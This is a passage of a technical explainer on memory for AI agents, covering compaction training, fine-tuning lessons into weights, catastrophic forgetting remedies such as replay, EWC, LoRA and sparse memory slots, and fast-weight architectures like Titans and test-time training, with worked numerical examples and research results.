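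The extra signals target memory more directly. They penalize the model for filling more than half of its main context with work it could have done in a branch. They also penalize failed tool calls and branches that another model judges to have strayed from their sub-task. These signals added 5.3 points on the research questions, equal to eight of the 150 in the test, and 1.6 points on the software problems. The research agent trained on 680 other questions from the same benchmark, so its result doesn't show that the skill carries over to different work.

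Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, made a similar comparison for compaction. Their main model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion weights and worked with a window of 80,000 tokens and up to three compactions. It wrote its own summaries. They tested it on 200 of the SWE-bench problems and on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
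| No compaction | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| Compaction without further training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary training, compaction added afterwards | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Training with compaction, but not on writing summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Training with compaction, including writing summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

On SWE-bench, each step added between 1.9 and 2.7 points. Scores varied by one or two points between runs, so any single step's contribution is uncertain. Still, the last two steps together added 3.9 points beyond ordinary practice at the task.

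Part of this depended on dividing the credit correctly. Training treats each stretch between compactions as a separate example. If the final reward counts at the end of every stretch, training treats an early summary as if it were as close to the result as the last edit. Li and colleagues therefore reduce the credit for each stretch according to how many tokens the model generated after it. Without this correction, the SWE-bench score fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

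They also got better summaries without training. The SWE-bench score of the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rose from 50.5% to 55.5% when another model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote its summaries. Full training raised it to 56.0%. A harness can switch summarizers without changing any weights. However, some of the gain may come from hints in the summaries about how to fix the bug.

### Judging a summary by what the agent does next

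Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a signal that doesn't have to wait for the end of the task. After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. The training software then checks how the same model would have continued with the original history still in its context:

distortion = Σ KL(P(next token | summary, later steps) ‖ P(next token | full history, later steps))

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The sum covers every token the agent generates until the next compaction or the end of the task. A summary gets a higher reward the less it changes the agent's behaviour. The version with the full history is also the teacher for the actions that follow the summary.

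With a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32,000-token window, the method scored 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% and 46.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with compaction. Rewarding the summaries without training the later actions in this way helped little, and it lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score to 56.7%.

The comparison stops at the next compaction, so it can miss the loss of constraints that matter only later. Suppose the web shop's agent works on shipping between its first and second compactions. It will probably behave the same with or without the instruction about the refunds columns, so a summary that drops the instruction scores just as well. Only the reward at the end of the task can penalize the omission, and that reward is noisy.

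### Models that laboratories train for compaction

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it said was trained to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI also trained later models, including GPT-6 Astra, with summarized conversations. According to Li and colleagues, Z.ai used CompactionRL to train its GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights.

It is hard to tell how much such training contributes to the finished products, because that requires comparing two versions of the same model that differ only in whether they were trained with compaction. Li and colleagues reported this comparison for their two smaller models but not for GLM-5.2.

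### Whether the skill carries over

There is good evidence that the skill transfers between kinds of reading. StateLM learned mostly from questions about novels, yet its 14-billion-weight version also improved from 54.1% to 64.4% on questions about long chat histories. MemAgent trained on answering questions but also wrote better summaries of government reports and meetings. In all these tasks, though, the text doesn't change while the model reads it, so success at them doesn't show that a model would keep the right notes while rewriting payment code.

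The skill also carries over to some other window sizes. Jiang and colleagues trained their model with a 32,000-token window, and it scored between 60% and 63% on BrowseComp-Plus with windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Larger changes to the harness reduce performance more. When Li and colleagues gave their trained GLM-4.5-Air a single window of 160,000 tokens and turned compaction off, its SWE-bench score fell from 66.4% to 61.8%. A version trained in the long window scored 64.0% in the same setup. In the opposite case, GLM-4.7-Flash was trained without compaction, and its score fell from 52.5% to 48.2% when the researchers turned compaction on. Moving to another company's harness would probably also change the tools and the format of the notes, so the loss could be greater.

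### Suppliers and the size of the harness

A customer who changes supplier can take the notes along, because they are ordinary text, but the skill of using them in a particular format is in the old model's weights and doesn't transfer. If the loss is around four or five points, as in these mismatches, it is a reason to hesitate before switching but would hardly prevent it. Customers would have a more serious problem if a supplier kept the summaries in a form they couldn't read or export. A customer using an open model can at least retrain it for a different harness.

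A component outside the model can also learn to manage memory. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a small controller that learns when to search the memory, how deeply to search and when to tidy it. The controller keeps its estimates in a table and uses simple signals, such as the memory's size and whether the agent has just repeated an action. It works with different memory stores, and a customer could in principle keep it when changing models, although estimates learned with one model may not suit another.

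As models improve, some of the harness should become unnecessary. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move from hand-written rules for managing memory towards systems in which training determines the whole process. The 235-billion-weight model's success with StateLM's tools suggests that general progress will replace some of those rules even without special training. But StateLM's harness still has to build the search index, store the notes and enforce the limits. It also replaces each deleted message with a placeholder, and these placeholders use up the context window over a long task. In CompactionRL, the harness still decides when to compact.

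Training also requires the harness to run the practice attempts under conditions close to those of the finished product. The model learns what to discard from the practice tasks, so, as with ACON, it may still drop an unusual constraint like the one about the finance export. A shop owner who needs to keep that instruction would do better to have the harness copy it word for word into every new context.

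## Learning from experience by changing the weights

Training a model to take better notes changes its weights, but the model still stores what it learns about the web shop in a file. A developer can also train the lessons themselves into the weights. The fact about the message queue is a poor candidate because it concerns only one shop. The broader habit of suspecting a missing service when unrelated tests fail together is a better candidate, since it should help even in codebases that have no notes.

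### From a log to new weights

Suppose a company has the logs of 10,000 coding sessions. A script selects the sessions in which many tests failed at once and then passed after the agent started a service, with no code changes in between. Requiring unchanged code excludes sessions in which a code fix might have made the tests pass.

Say this leaves 300 sessions. The developer turns each into a training example. The input is what the agent saw when the tests failed, and the target is the check it should have made next. If the agent rewrote working code before making that check, she cuts those steps. She also removes passwords and customer names. Then she adds sessions in which a batch of tests failed because of a real error in shared code. Without these, the model could reach a low loss by checking for missing services after every failure.

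For each example, the loss is

loss = −ln P(target | input)

The loss is 3.0 if the model gives the right check a probability of 5%, and 0.5 if it gives it 60%. The training software calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for several hundred small batches.

The new version then needs two kinds of test. Testing it on unfamiliar codebases with missing services shows whether the model has learned the habit or only memorized 300 sessions. A regression test repeats a fixed set of older tasks to find out what the training damaged. But on 500 tasks with a success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so nobody would notice an update that lowers the rate by half a point. Twenty such updates would add up to a ten-point loss. Testing each version against the original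 as well as its predecessor would reveal the decline much sooner.

If the results are good, the company gives the new version to a small share of users first and keeps the old weights in case it has to restore them.

### Why a new task can undo an old one

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The old task has the input (1, 1) and the correct output 2, which the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 produce. The new task has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 0. The second input is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the new task and training moves only w₁. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of one half, every step halves w₁:

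| Steps on the new task | w₁ | w₂ | New task (should be 0) | Old task (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Many | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new loss doesn't include the old task, so nothing in the training preserves performance on it. The model could have solved both tasks with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, but training on the new task alone led to weights that solve only that task.

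Sometimes a fine-tuned language model stops applying knowledge that its weights still contain. Hou and colleagues describe work on this "spurious forgetting". Freezing the lowest layers during training largely prevented it.

### Replay, penalties, adapters and sparse updates

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, the sum of the old and new tasks' losses is lowest at exactly w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. Hou and colleagues report that replay also works at a realistic scale, where using a small amount of the original text and gradually increasing the step size at the start let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn from new text with almost no drop in performance on the old.

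The old data needed for rehearsal can be hard to get. A customer who fine-tunes an open model rarely has the text it was trained on, and a supplier may have no right to keep customers' logs. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount of material to rehearse grows as the model learns more.

A penalty can protect old abilities without the old data. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. It adds a charge for moving weights that matter to earlier tasks:

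L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's behaviour on the old task depends on that weight. It is the squared rate at which the log-probability of the model's output changes with the weight, averaged over many outputs.

In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to the old task, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. The new task's output is then 0.5 instead of 0 and the old task's is 1.5 instead of 2, so the model gets both wrong. Raising λ would reduce the old task's error but increase the new task's. The penalty is calculated separately for each weight, so it doesn't reflect that lowering w₁ does no harm to the old task if w₂ rises by the same amount. Training with a penalty that has a separate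 number for every pair of weights would find the solution to both tasks, but a model with 70 billion weights would need more than 10²¹ such numbers.

Adapters avoid the conflict by leaving the main weights alone. Take one matrix of 8192 by 8192 weights, which holds 67,108,864 values. LoRA keeps this matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

B has 8192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 values, or 0.39% as many as W. The adapter's rank, 16, limits how complicated the change can be. The harness can switch the adapter off to protect old abilities, but it needs a way to detect when to do so. While the adapter is on, it can disrupt those abilities like any other change to the weights. Lin and colleagues cite earlier findings that LoRA forgets less than full training but also learns less.

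Their own method tries to store each new fact in its own part of the weights. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For every token, the model reads from a few of the best-matching slots. Training every slot the model reads for a new fact still causes forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore give high scores to slots that the model reads often for the new fact but rarely for 1,000 batches of ordinary text. In the main test, each update trained only the 500 highest-scoring slots, about 0.05% of the pool.

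They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. The score (F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) fell by these proportions:

| What the training changed | Fall in score on the separate questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A LoRA adapter | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. LoRA's poor result shows that training only a few values isn't enough to protect a model, because those values still affect every answer.

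This test is harsh on ordinary training because each batch consisted of 64 rewordings of one fact, with nothing else to preserve the model's general abilities. When the model learned from longer and more varied documents, full training and LoRA matched the sparse method on the new material, though they still caused more forgetting. The sparse method also requires a model with memory slots. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to an existing model with half a billion weights and report minimal forgetting. Both papers concentrate on facts. A habit such as checking for missing services may depend on the same general-purpose slots as other coding work, in which case selecting rarely used slots would help less.

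### Training notes into the weights

Notes already contain much of what an agent has learned, and context distillation transfers their effect to the weights. The model with the notes in its context acts as the teacher. The same model without them is the student, and training makes its output match the teacher's:

loss = Σ KL(P(next token | notes, request) ‖ P(next token | request))

*RECAP* also uses KL as its measure of distance when judging summaries. For the web shop, a developer would generate many requests such as "run the payment tests", let the model answer them with the notes, and then train it to give the same answers without the notes.

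Context distillation appears in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which compares using it repeatedly to loading a long-term memory. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) tested it on ten language tasks, scoring the model's answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The model scored 43.4 with full instructions and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions, so it kept about three-quarters of their benefit while reading one-eleventh as many tokens.

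Distillation transfers only what affects the model's answers to the practice requests. If no practice request involves the refunds table, the model answers the same way with or without the ban on renaming that table's columns, so training doesn't store the ban in the weights.

Replacing an old lesson also takes varied practice. Snell and colleagues trained a model to associate each of several numbers with a different task, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number's practice set contained only the usual inputs for its task, the model learned to recognize the inputs and largely ignored the number. Given the wrong number, it performed the task usually paired with the input 61% of the time. Mixing the inputs reduced this to 16%. If the web shop moves its message queue to a hosted service, the developer would have to practise the new procedure in many situations, or it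 might return to the old one in some of them.

### SEAL and self-written training data

A model can learn to write its own practice material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which can be a list of the passage's implications. The software trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, and the copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing the passage. If it does better than before the training, reinforcement learning makes self-edits of that kind more likely. SEAL's model writes only the data and sometimes the training settings, whereas the model in the experiment described earlier edited its weights directly.

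Training on the passages themselves gave 33.5% correct answers, and training on SEAL's self-edits gave 47.0%. The self-edits also worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second test, a model with one billion weights chose how to train itself on simple visual puzzles. Over five attempts at each of eight puzzles, its choices led to a correct answer 29 times out of 40 (72.5%), compared with eight (20%) before it had practised choosing. The test was small, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

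To score a self-edit, the software has to train a copy of the model on it and test that copy. One round of practice on the 11 training puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each, took 165 training runs. Each copy learned from a single self-edit, so the puzzle results don't show what happens when one model learns from hundreds in sequence. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the system, including one that changes its harness.

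### Learning from the model's own attempts

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training a model with three billion weights on maths, science questions and using software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare ones that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell as the model improved on the new task, most sharply in maths.

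They argue that this happens because most tasks have many correct answers. Suppose an agent can start the message queue with either of two commands and already uses the first one nine times in ten. If the human examples all use the second, supervised fine-tuning teaches the agent to stop using the first, even though it worked. Reinforcement learning rewards both commands, so the agent mostly keeps using the first.

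They measured how far each trained model had moved from the original by the KL divergence between the two models' answers on the new task. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language model. In the small network, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the training answers were chosen to stay as close as possible to the network's original behaviour. Old abilities therefore seem to be protected by staying close to the original model, which reinforcement learning does by default.

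*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights. Many reinforcement learning methods include an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most tests. The benefit came from training on the model's own current output. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially, but using answers the original model had written before training was not.

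They also ran a simulation that shows where reinforcement learning's advantage might disappear. They represented a model's behaviour as a single bell curve and trained it towards a second one. Reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old behaviour than supervised fine-tuning did (0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the model had a separate curve for the new task, supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact. A large language model can behave in many ways, so it probably resembles the second case more.

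Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and much everyday work has none. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get a similar effect from examples alone. For each request, the teacher is the model with an expert's answer in its context. The student is the same model without that answer. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. This is context distillation applied to text the student wrote.

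One of their tests used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which the model had never seen:

| Method | All details correct | Questions that use the facts indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation also let one model learn three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, while a model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost each skill once it began learning the next. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. The teacher also has to be good at learning from examples. Self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, but seven points better on one with 14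 billion. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although it had been given no text.

The examples came from experts, and the paper leaves noisy ones to future work. An agent's logs contain many mistakes, so this is a large gap for continual learning on the job. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives the teacher error messages instead of expert answers, which is closer to what a coding agent has. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that there is a different weakness, because the student treats the teacher's output as the complete solution and is trained to match it fully. Nothing in the method limits the damage if the example is wrong.

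### Forgetting over five tasks

Most of this evidence comes from teaching a model one new task and testing its older abilities. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models on five visual reasoning tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. They argue that earlier tests made forgetting look mild because they used datasets that the models had probably been trained on before. For example, one earlier study tested a model on data two to seven years older than the model.

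These are their results for a model with four billion weights. GSPO is a reinforcement learning method, like GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method. Before training, the model scored 59.5% on a set of unrelated benchmarks.

| Method | Average on each task just after learning it | Average after all five tasks | Unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
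| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

The averages include the fifth task, which the model learned last and had no time to forget. On the other four, the model lost about 18 points with GSPO and about 28 with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting, but a company could hardly release a coding agent that had lost 18 points on its earlier tasks.

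Luo and colleagues argue that developers measure closeness to the old model on the wrong data. Unless the old and new tasks are similar, a model can stay close to the old one on the new task while its behaviour on old tasks drifts. This limits the finding in *RL's Razor* but doesn't contradict it, because that study measured forgetting after one new task at a time. Luo and colleagues also write that penalizing distance from the old model on the new task fails to prevent forgetting. Their results are mixed. GRPO with such a penalty finished at 52.2% on this model, nearly four points higher than without it, but the benefit was inconsistent across the three model sizes they tested.

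CPO resembles elastic weight consolidation but uses less computation to decide which weights matter. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalizes later training in proportion to how far it moves them. Protecting random weights instead gave a final average of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. The form of the penalty matters too, since squaring each movement, as elastic weight consolidation does, gave 57.4%. A squared penalty is close to zero for small movements, and Luo and colleagues think that many small movements added up to a large change.

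CPO's result is encouraging, but it comes from only five tasks on the researchers' own benchmark. The set of protected weights grows with each task, so an agent that learns something every week might eventually have too few free weights left.

### Cursor and Engram

Some companies already train on what their users do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 post, describes how the code editor company Cursor trains its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a new version, recorded which suggestions users accepted, and used the results for the next training step. It said each cycle took one and a half to two hours. It claimed that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

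This is reinforcement learning on the model's own current output, the kind of training that *Retaining by Doing* favors. However, Cursor's figures only cover suggestions, so they don't show whether the model forgot anything. Programmers also decide quickly whether to accept an edit, and may accept one that causes a bug the following week. All users get the same new weights, so the model learns what programmers generally accept and can't keep one company's habits separate from another's.

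Engram, a start-up, wants to train a separate model for each team. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explained the plan on a podcast reproduced in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Lin is also the first author of the paper on sparse memory finetuning. Engram turns a team's documents, conversations and feedback into training data and trains adapters on them. The founders say that they are working with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, and that a model trained this way could understand a company as well as someone who has worked there for years.

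Biderman says the approach can cut token use by a factor of 100, because the model no longer has to search for and reread documents. In his example, the model answers a question within 100 tokens, where the best frontier models would use 100,000. That is a factor of 1,000, so the example is presumably a favorable case. These are company claims, and the founders gave no measured results in the discussion.

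They don't propose to put everything in the weights. Biderman compares written notes to sticky notes, which he says people should never give up, and he admits that facts which change often are hard to train in. He thinks the hard part is deciding what belongs in the weights. Engram needs direct access to a model's weights, so it can work most easily with open models. Suppliers of closed models can offer adapters themselves, and Transformer notes that Google already lets customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform.

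### The cost of rereading and the cost of an adapter

Whether an adapter saves money depends on how many tokens it makes unnecessary and how often:

calls to break even = cost of training / (tokens saved per call × price per token)

Suppose the web shop's notes are 20,000 tokens long and the harness includes them in every call. At the cached price quoted earlier for Claude Fable 5, $1 per million tokens, reading them costs 2 cents a call. If generating the data, training an adapter and testing it cost $100 (an invented figure), the adapter pays for itself after 5,000 calls, or ten days for an agent that makes 500 calls a day.

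If the notes change every week, the adapter never breaks even, because a week of rereading costs $70 and a new adapter costs $100. With an open model at a tenth of the price per token, the break-even point rises to 50,000 calls. The adapter may also reproduce only part of the notes' effect, as in the experiment by Snell and colleagues, so it may do the job worse even when it is cheaper.

The calculation looks much better for an adapter that replaces searching. At the uncached price of $10 per million tokens, reading 100,000 tokens to answer one question costs $1. An adapter that made this reading unnecessary would pay for itself after 100 questions. Engram's case therefore depends mostly on whether its adapters let an agent answer such questions without the documents.

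The supplier also has to serve every customer's adapter, which takes much less space if the adapters are kept separate from the model's weights. For a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, a rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices has about 207 million values. At two bytes per value, the adapter takes up 0.4 GB and the model 140 GB. Merging each adapter into the weights would require a full copy of the model per customer, or 140,000 GB for 1,000 customers. Separate adapters would require one copy of the model and about 400 GB of adapters, most of which can stay in cheaper storage until their customers send requests.

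Separate adapters slow the model down somewhat. To generate a token, the hardware reads all the model's weights from memory, and it spreads this work over many requests that it handles together. If 32 requests come from 32 different customers, it also has to read 32 adapters, about 13 GB in all, which increases the amount of data read by roughly a tenth. The supplier also can't process common instructions once and reuse the cached values for every customer, because each adapter changes those values.

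An adapter only fits the base model it was trained with. When the supplier replaces that model, it has to retrain every customer's adapter, so it needs to keep the notes or logs it trained them on.

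## Models whose internal memory updates as they read

Lessons trained into a model's weights help an agent only after the training is finished, whereas a model with fast weights changes as it reads. Its trained weights stay fixed, but a separate set of numbers, called the state, changes every few tokens by a rule learned in training. The state stays the same size however much the model reads, unlike the key-value cache of an ordinary transformer, which keeps growing. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut wrote about fast weights in 1987, but tests in language models with a billion or more weights are recent.

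### Storing two facts in a matrix

The simplest state is a matrix M. The model looks something up by multiplying M by a key k, a list of numbers that stands for a question. The result, Mk, should equal the value v, which stands for the answer. Half the squared error gives the loss:

ℓ = ½‖Mk − v‖²

The entry in row i and column j of M affects only the i-th number in Mk, and does so in proportion to the j-th number in k. Raising that entry slightly therefore changes the loss at the rate (Mk − v)ᵢkⱼ. Together, these rates form the gradient (Mk − v)kᵀ, and a step of size η against it gives the update, known as the delta rule:

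M ← M − η(Mk − v)kᵀ

If the key has length 1 and η = 1, a single step makes Mk exactly equal to v.

Suppose k₁ = (1, 0) stands for "what do the payment tests need?" and v₁ = (1, 0) for "the message queue". The refund tests need the database instead, so k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0, 1). The two questions are similar, and their keys overlap by k₁ · k₂ = 0.6. M starts out as zeros, and the model stores one fact after the other:

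| Last fact stored | Rows of M | Answer for payment tests, should be (1, 0) | Answer for refund tests, should be (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Payment tests | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| Refund tests | (0.64, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

Storing the second fact damages the first. Before the second update, the error for the refund tests is (0.6, −1). Correcting this error also shifts the payment answer by 0.6 times as much, because the keys overlap by 0.6. The payment answer is now a nearly even mixture of the queue and the database. If the keys were at right angles, their overlap would be zero and the second update would leave the first fact intact.

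Reading both facts again would reduce the remaining error to 36%, and further rounds would remove almost all of it, but an agent working through a log usually reads each line once. Rereading would not let M store an arbitrary third fact exactly, because any third key in two dimensions is a combination of the first two, and M's correct answers for those determine its answer for the third. Similarly, a matrix with 128 columns can store at most 128 arbitrary pairs exactly, whereas a key-value cache adds a new pair for every token.

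### Test-time training layers

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces a transformer's attention with layers whose state is a small model. This model is a matrix in one version and a two-layer neural network in the other; the network can store more complicated relationships. Each layer turns a token into a key and a value, then takes a gradient step that makes its state better at predicting the value from the key.

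Training happens in two loops. The inner loop updates the state as the model reads, both in training and in use. The outer loop runs only before release. It adjusts everything else so that the model predicts text well while its state changes. This includes the matrices that produce the keys and values, which determine what the state records.

Updating after every token would be slow because each step would have to wait for the one before, so the layers compute the gradients for 16 tokens at once. Smaller groups gave better predictions but used the hardware less efficiently.

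The researchers compared models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights with a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent model with a simpler state. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity should fall over the course of a text, because the model has more context for each prediction. In texts of 32,000 tokens, it kept falling for the transformer and both versions of the new layers, but levelled off after about 16,000 tokens for Mamba. The version with a neural network as its state seemed more promising on long texts, but it was slow because its larger state had to be moved in and out of the hardware's memory.

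### Surprise, momentum and decay in Titans

A state that only accumulates corrections eventually fills up. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a way to forget, along with a momentum term. In the notation used above, with β for momentum and α for decay, their update is

S ← βS − η × gradient

M ← (1 − α)M + S

M is now a small neural network in most of the paper's tests. The paper calls the gradient "surprise" because it is zero when the memory returns the right value and large when the memory is badly wrong. S carries over part of the surprise from earlier tokens, and α removes a share of everything stored. The model calculates α, β and η from each token, so it can forget more when the subject changes.

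They justify momentum by analogy with people, who tend to remember what follows a surprising event as well as the event itself. At the web shop, a connection error might be surprising, while the next lines, which name the message queue, look routine. The analogy is loose, because momentum mainly repeats the earlier correction and does little to strengthen the storage of later lines. Momentum still helped in practice, since removing it from the memory module lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 87.1%. Removing decay lowered accuracy to 85.6%.

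Decay has to be very slow for an agent that works for days. With α fixed at 0.001, 37% of a stored fact would remain after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. To keep the fact about the queue for two weeks, the model would have to set α very close to zero for nearly every token.

Titans also has ordinary attention for recent text. In the variant that did best on long texts, the model retrieves information from its memory for each new segment and passes it to attention along with the segment. The models had 170 to 760 million weights. At the largest size, this variant averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best competing model that mixed attention with a recurrent state. It found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text 97.4% of the time, compared with 5.4% for DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without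 decay, and 4.4% for a model with test-time training layers.

Titans also beat GPT-4 on questions about facts scattered through very long documents, but only Titans had been trained on that kind of question. Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified.

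### Hope and memories that change at different speeds

A transformer's attention takes in each new token immediately, while its feed-forward layers, which hold much of what it learned in training, don't change during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two extremes of update speed and adds speeds in between. Its model, Hope, has a chain of feed-forward blocks, each of which updates after a different number of tokens. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but overwrite what they stored sooner. The input first passes through a version of Titans that also adjusts how it computes its keys, values and step sizes as it reads.

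The researchers trained Hope from scratch with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger version averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. They also converted Llama 3 models with up to eight billion weights by making the feed-forward blocks updatable and training the models on another 15 billion tokens.

One experiment comes closer to continual learning. Models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English from material in their context. An ordinary model translated far worse after learning the languages one after the other than after learning each separately. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, lost almost none of its translation ability. The result covers only two languages, and Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general. They regard forgetting as a natural consequence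 of compressing experience into limited space.

A changing state also helps with problems where each step depends on the last. One test asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which resembles working out whether the message queue is running after a long series of start and stop commands. Hope scored 100% on both sets of strings, while a transformer scored 46.4% on one and zero on the other. (An agent with tools could simply check whether the queue is running.)

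### Training on the text while reading it

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes TTT-E2E, a model that keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads, without a separate memory module. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes one gradient step on feed-forward layers in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed during reading, which protects what the model learned before release.

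Applying such updates to an ordinary model helped only slightly in a small trial, because the model hadn't been trained with them. TTT-E2E is therefore trained with the updates running. The model updates its weights as it reads each training text, and the training process then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total prediction error along the way. This is slow because it requires calculating how the result of each gradient step depends on the weights before it. On texts of 8,000 tokens, a short length typical of where developers do most of their training, TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as an ordinary transformer.

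Tandon and colleagues compared the largest model, which had three billion weights, with a transformer using full attention, two forms of attention that need less compute, and three recurrent designs. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, the model's prediction loss stayed slightly below that of full attention, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet (DeltaNet with decay added) did worse relative to full attention as the texts grew longer. The model also read the longest texts 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention transformer.

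However, most of TTT-E2E's advantage in loss came from early in each text, including the first 1,000 tokens, before it had made any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because its starting weights only have to suit the text just ahead, since later updates will adapt them to the rest. The lower loss is therefore good evidence that TTT-E2E keeps up with full attention on long texts, but weak evidence that its memory is better.

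### Exact details

A model can predict text well without recalling every detail of it. Tandon and colleagues also hid a passkey in long texts and asked their models, each with three billion parameters, to retrieve it. The model with sliding-window attention could read only the latest 8,000 tokens and had no other memory, while the recurrent designs and TTT-E2E had the same window plus an internal state.

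| Length of text | Share inside the window | Full attention | Sliding window only | Gated DeltaNet | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 tokens | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 tokens | 25% | 100% | 26% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 tokens | 6% | 99% | 7% | 7% | 6% |

The success rate closely followed the share of the text still inside the attention window. The models apparently found the pass-key when it was in the window and almost never otherwise, so their states contributed almost nothing to this task.

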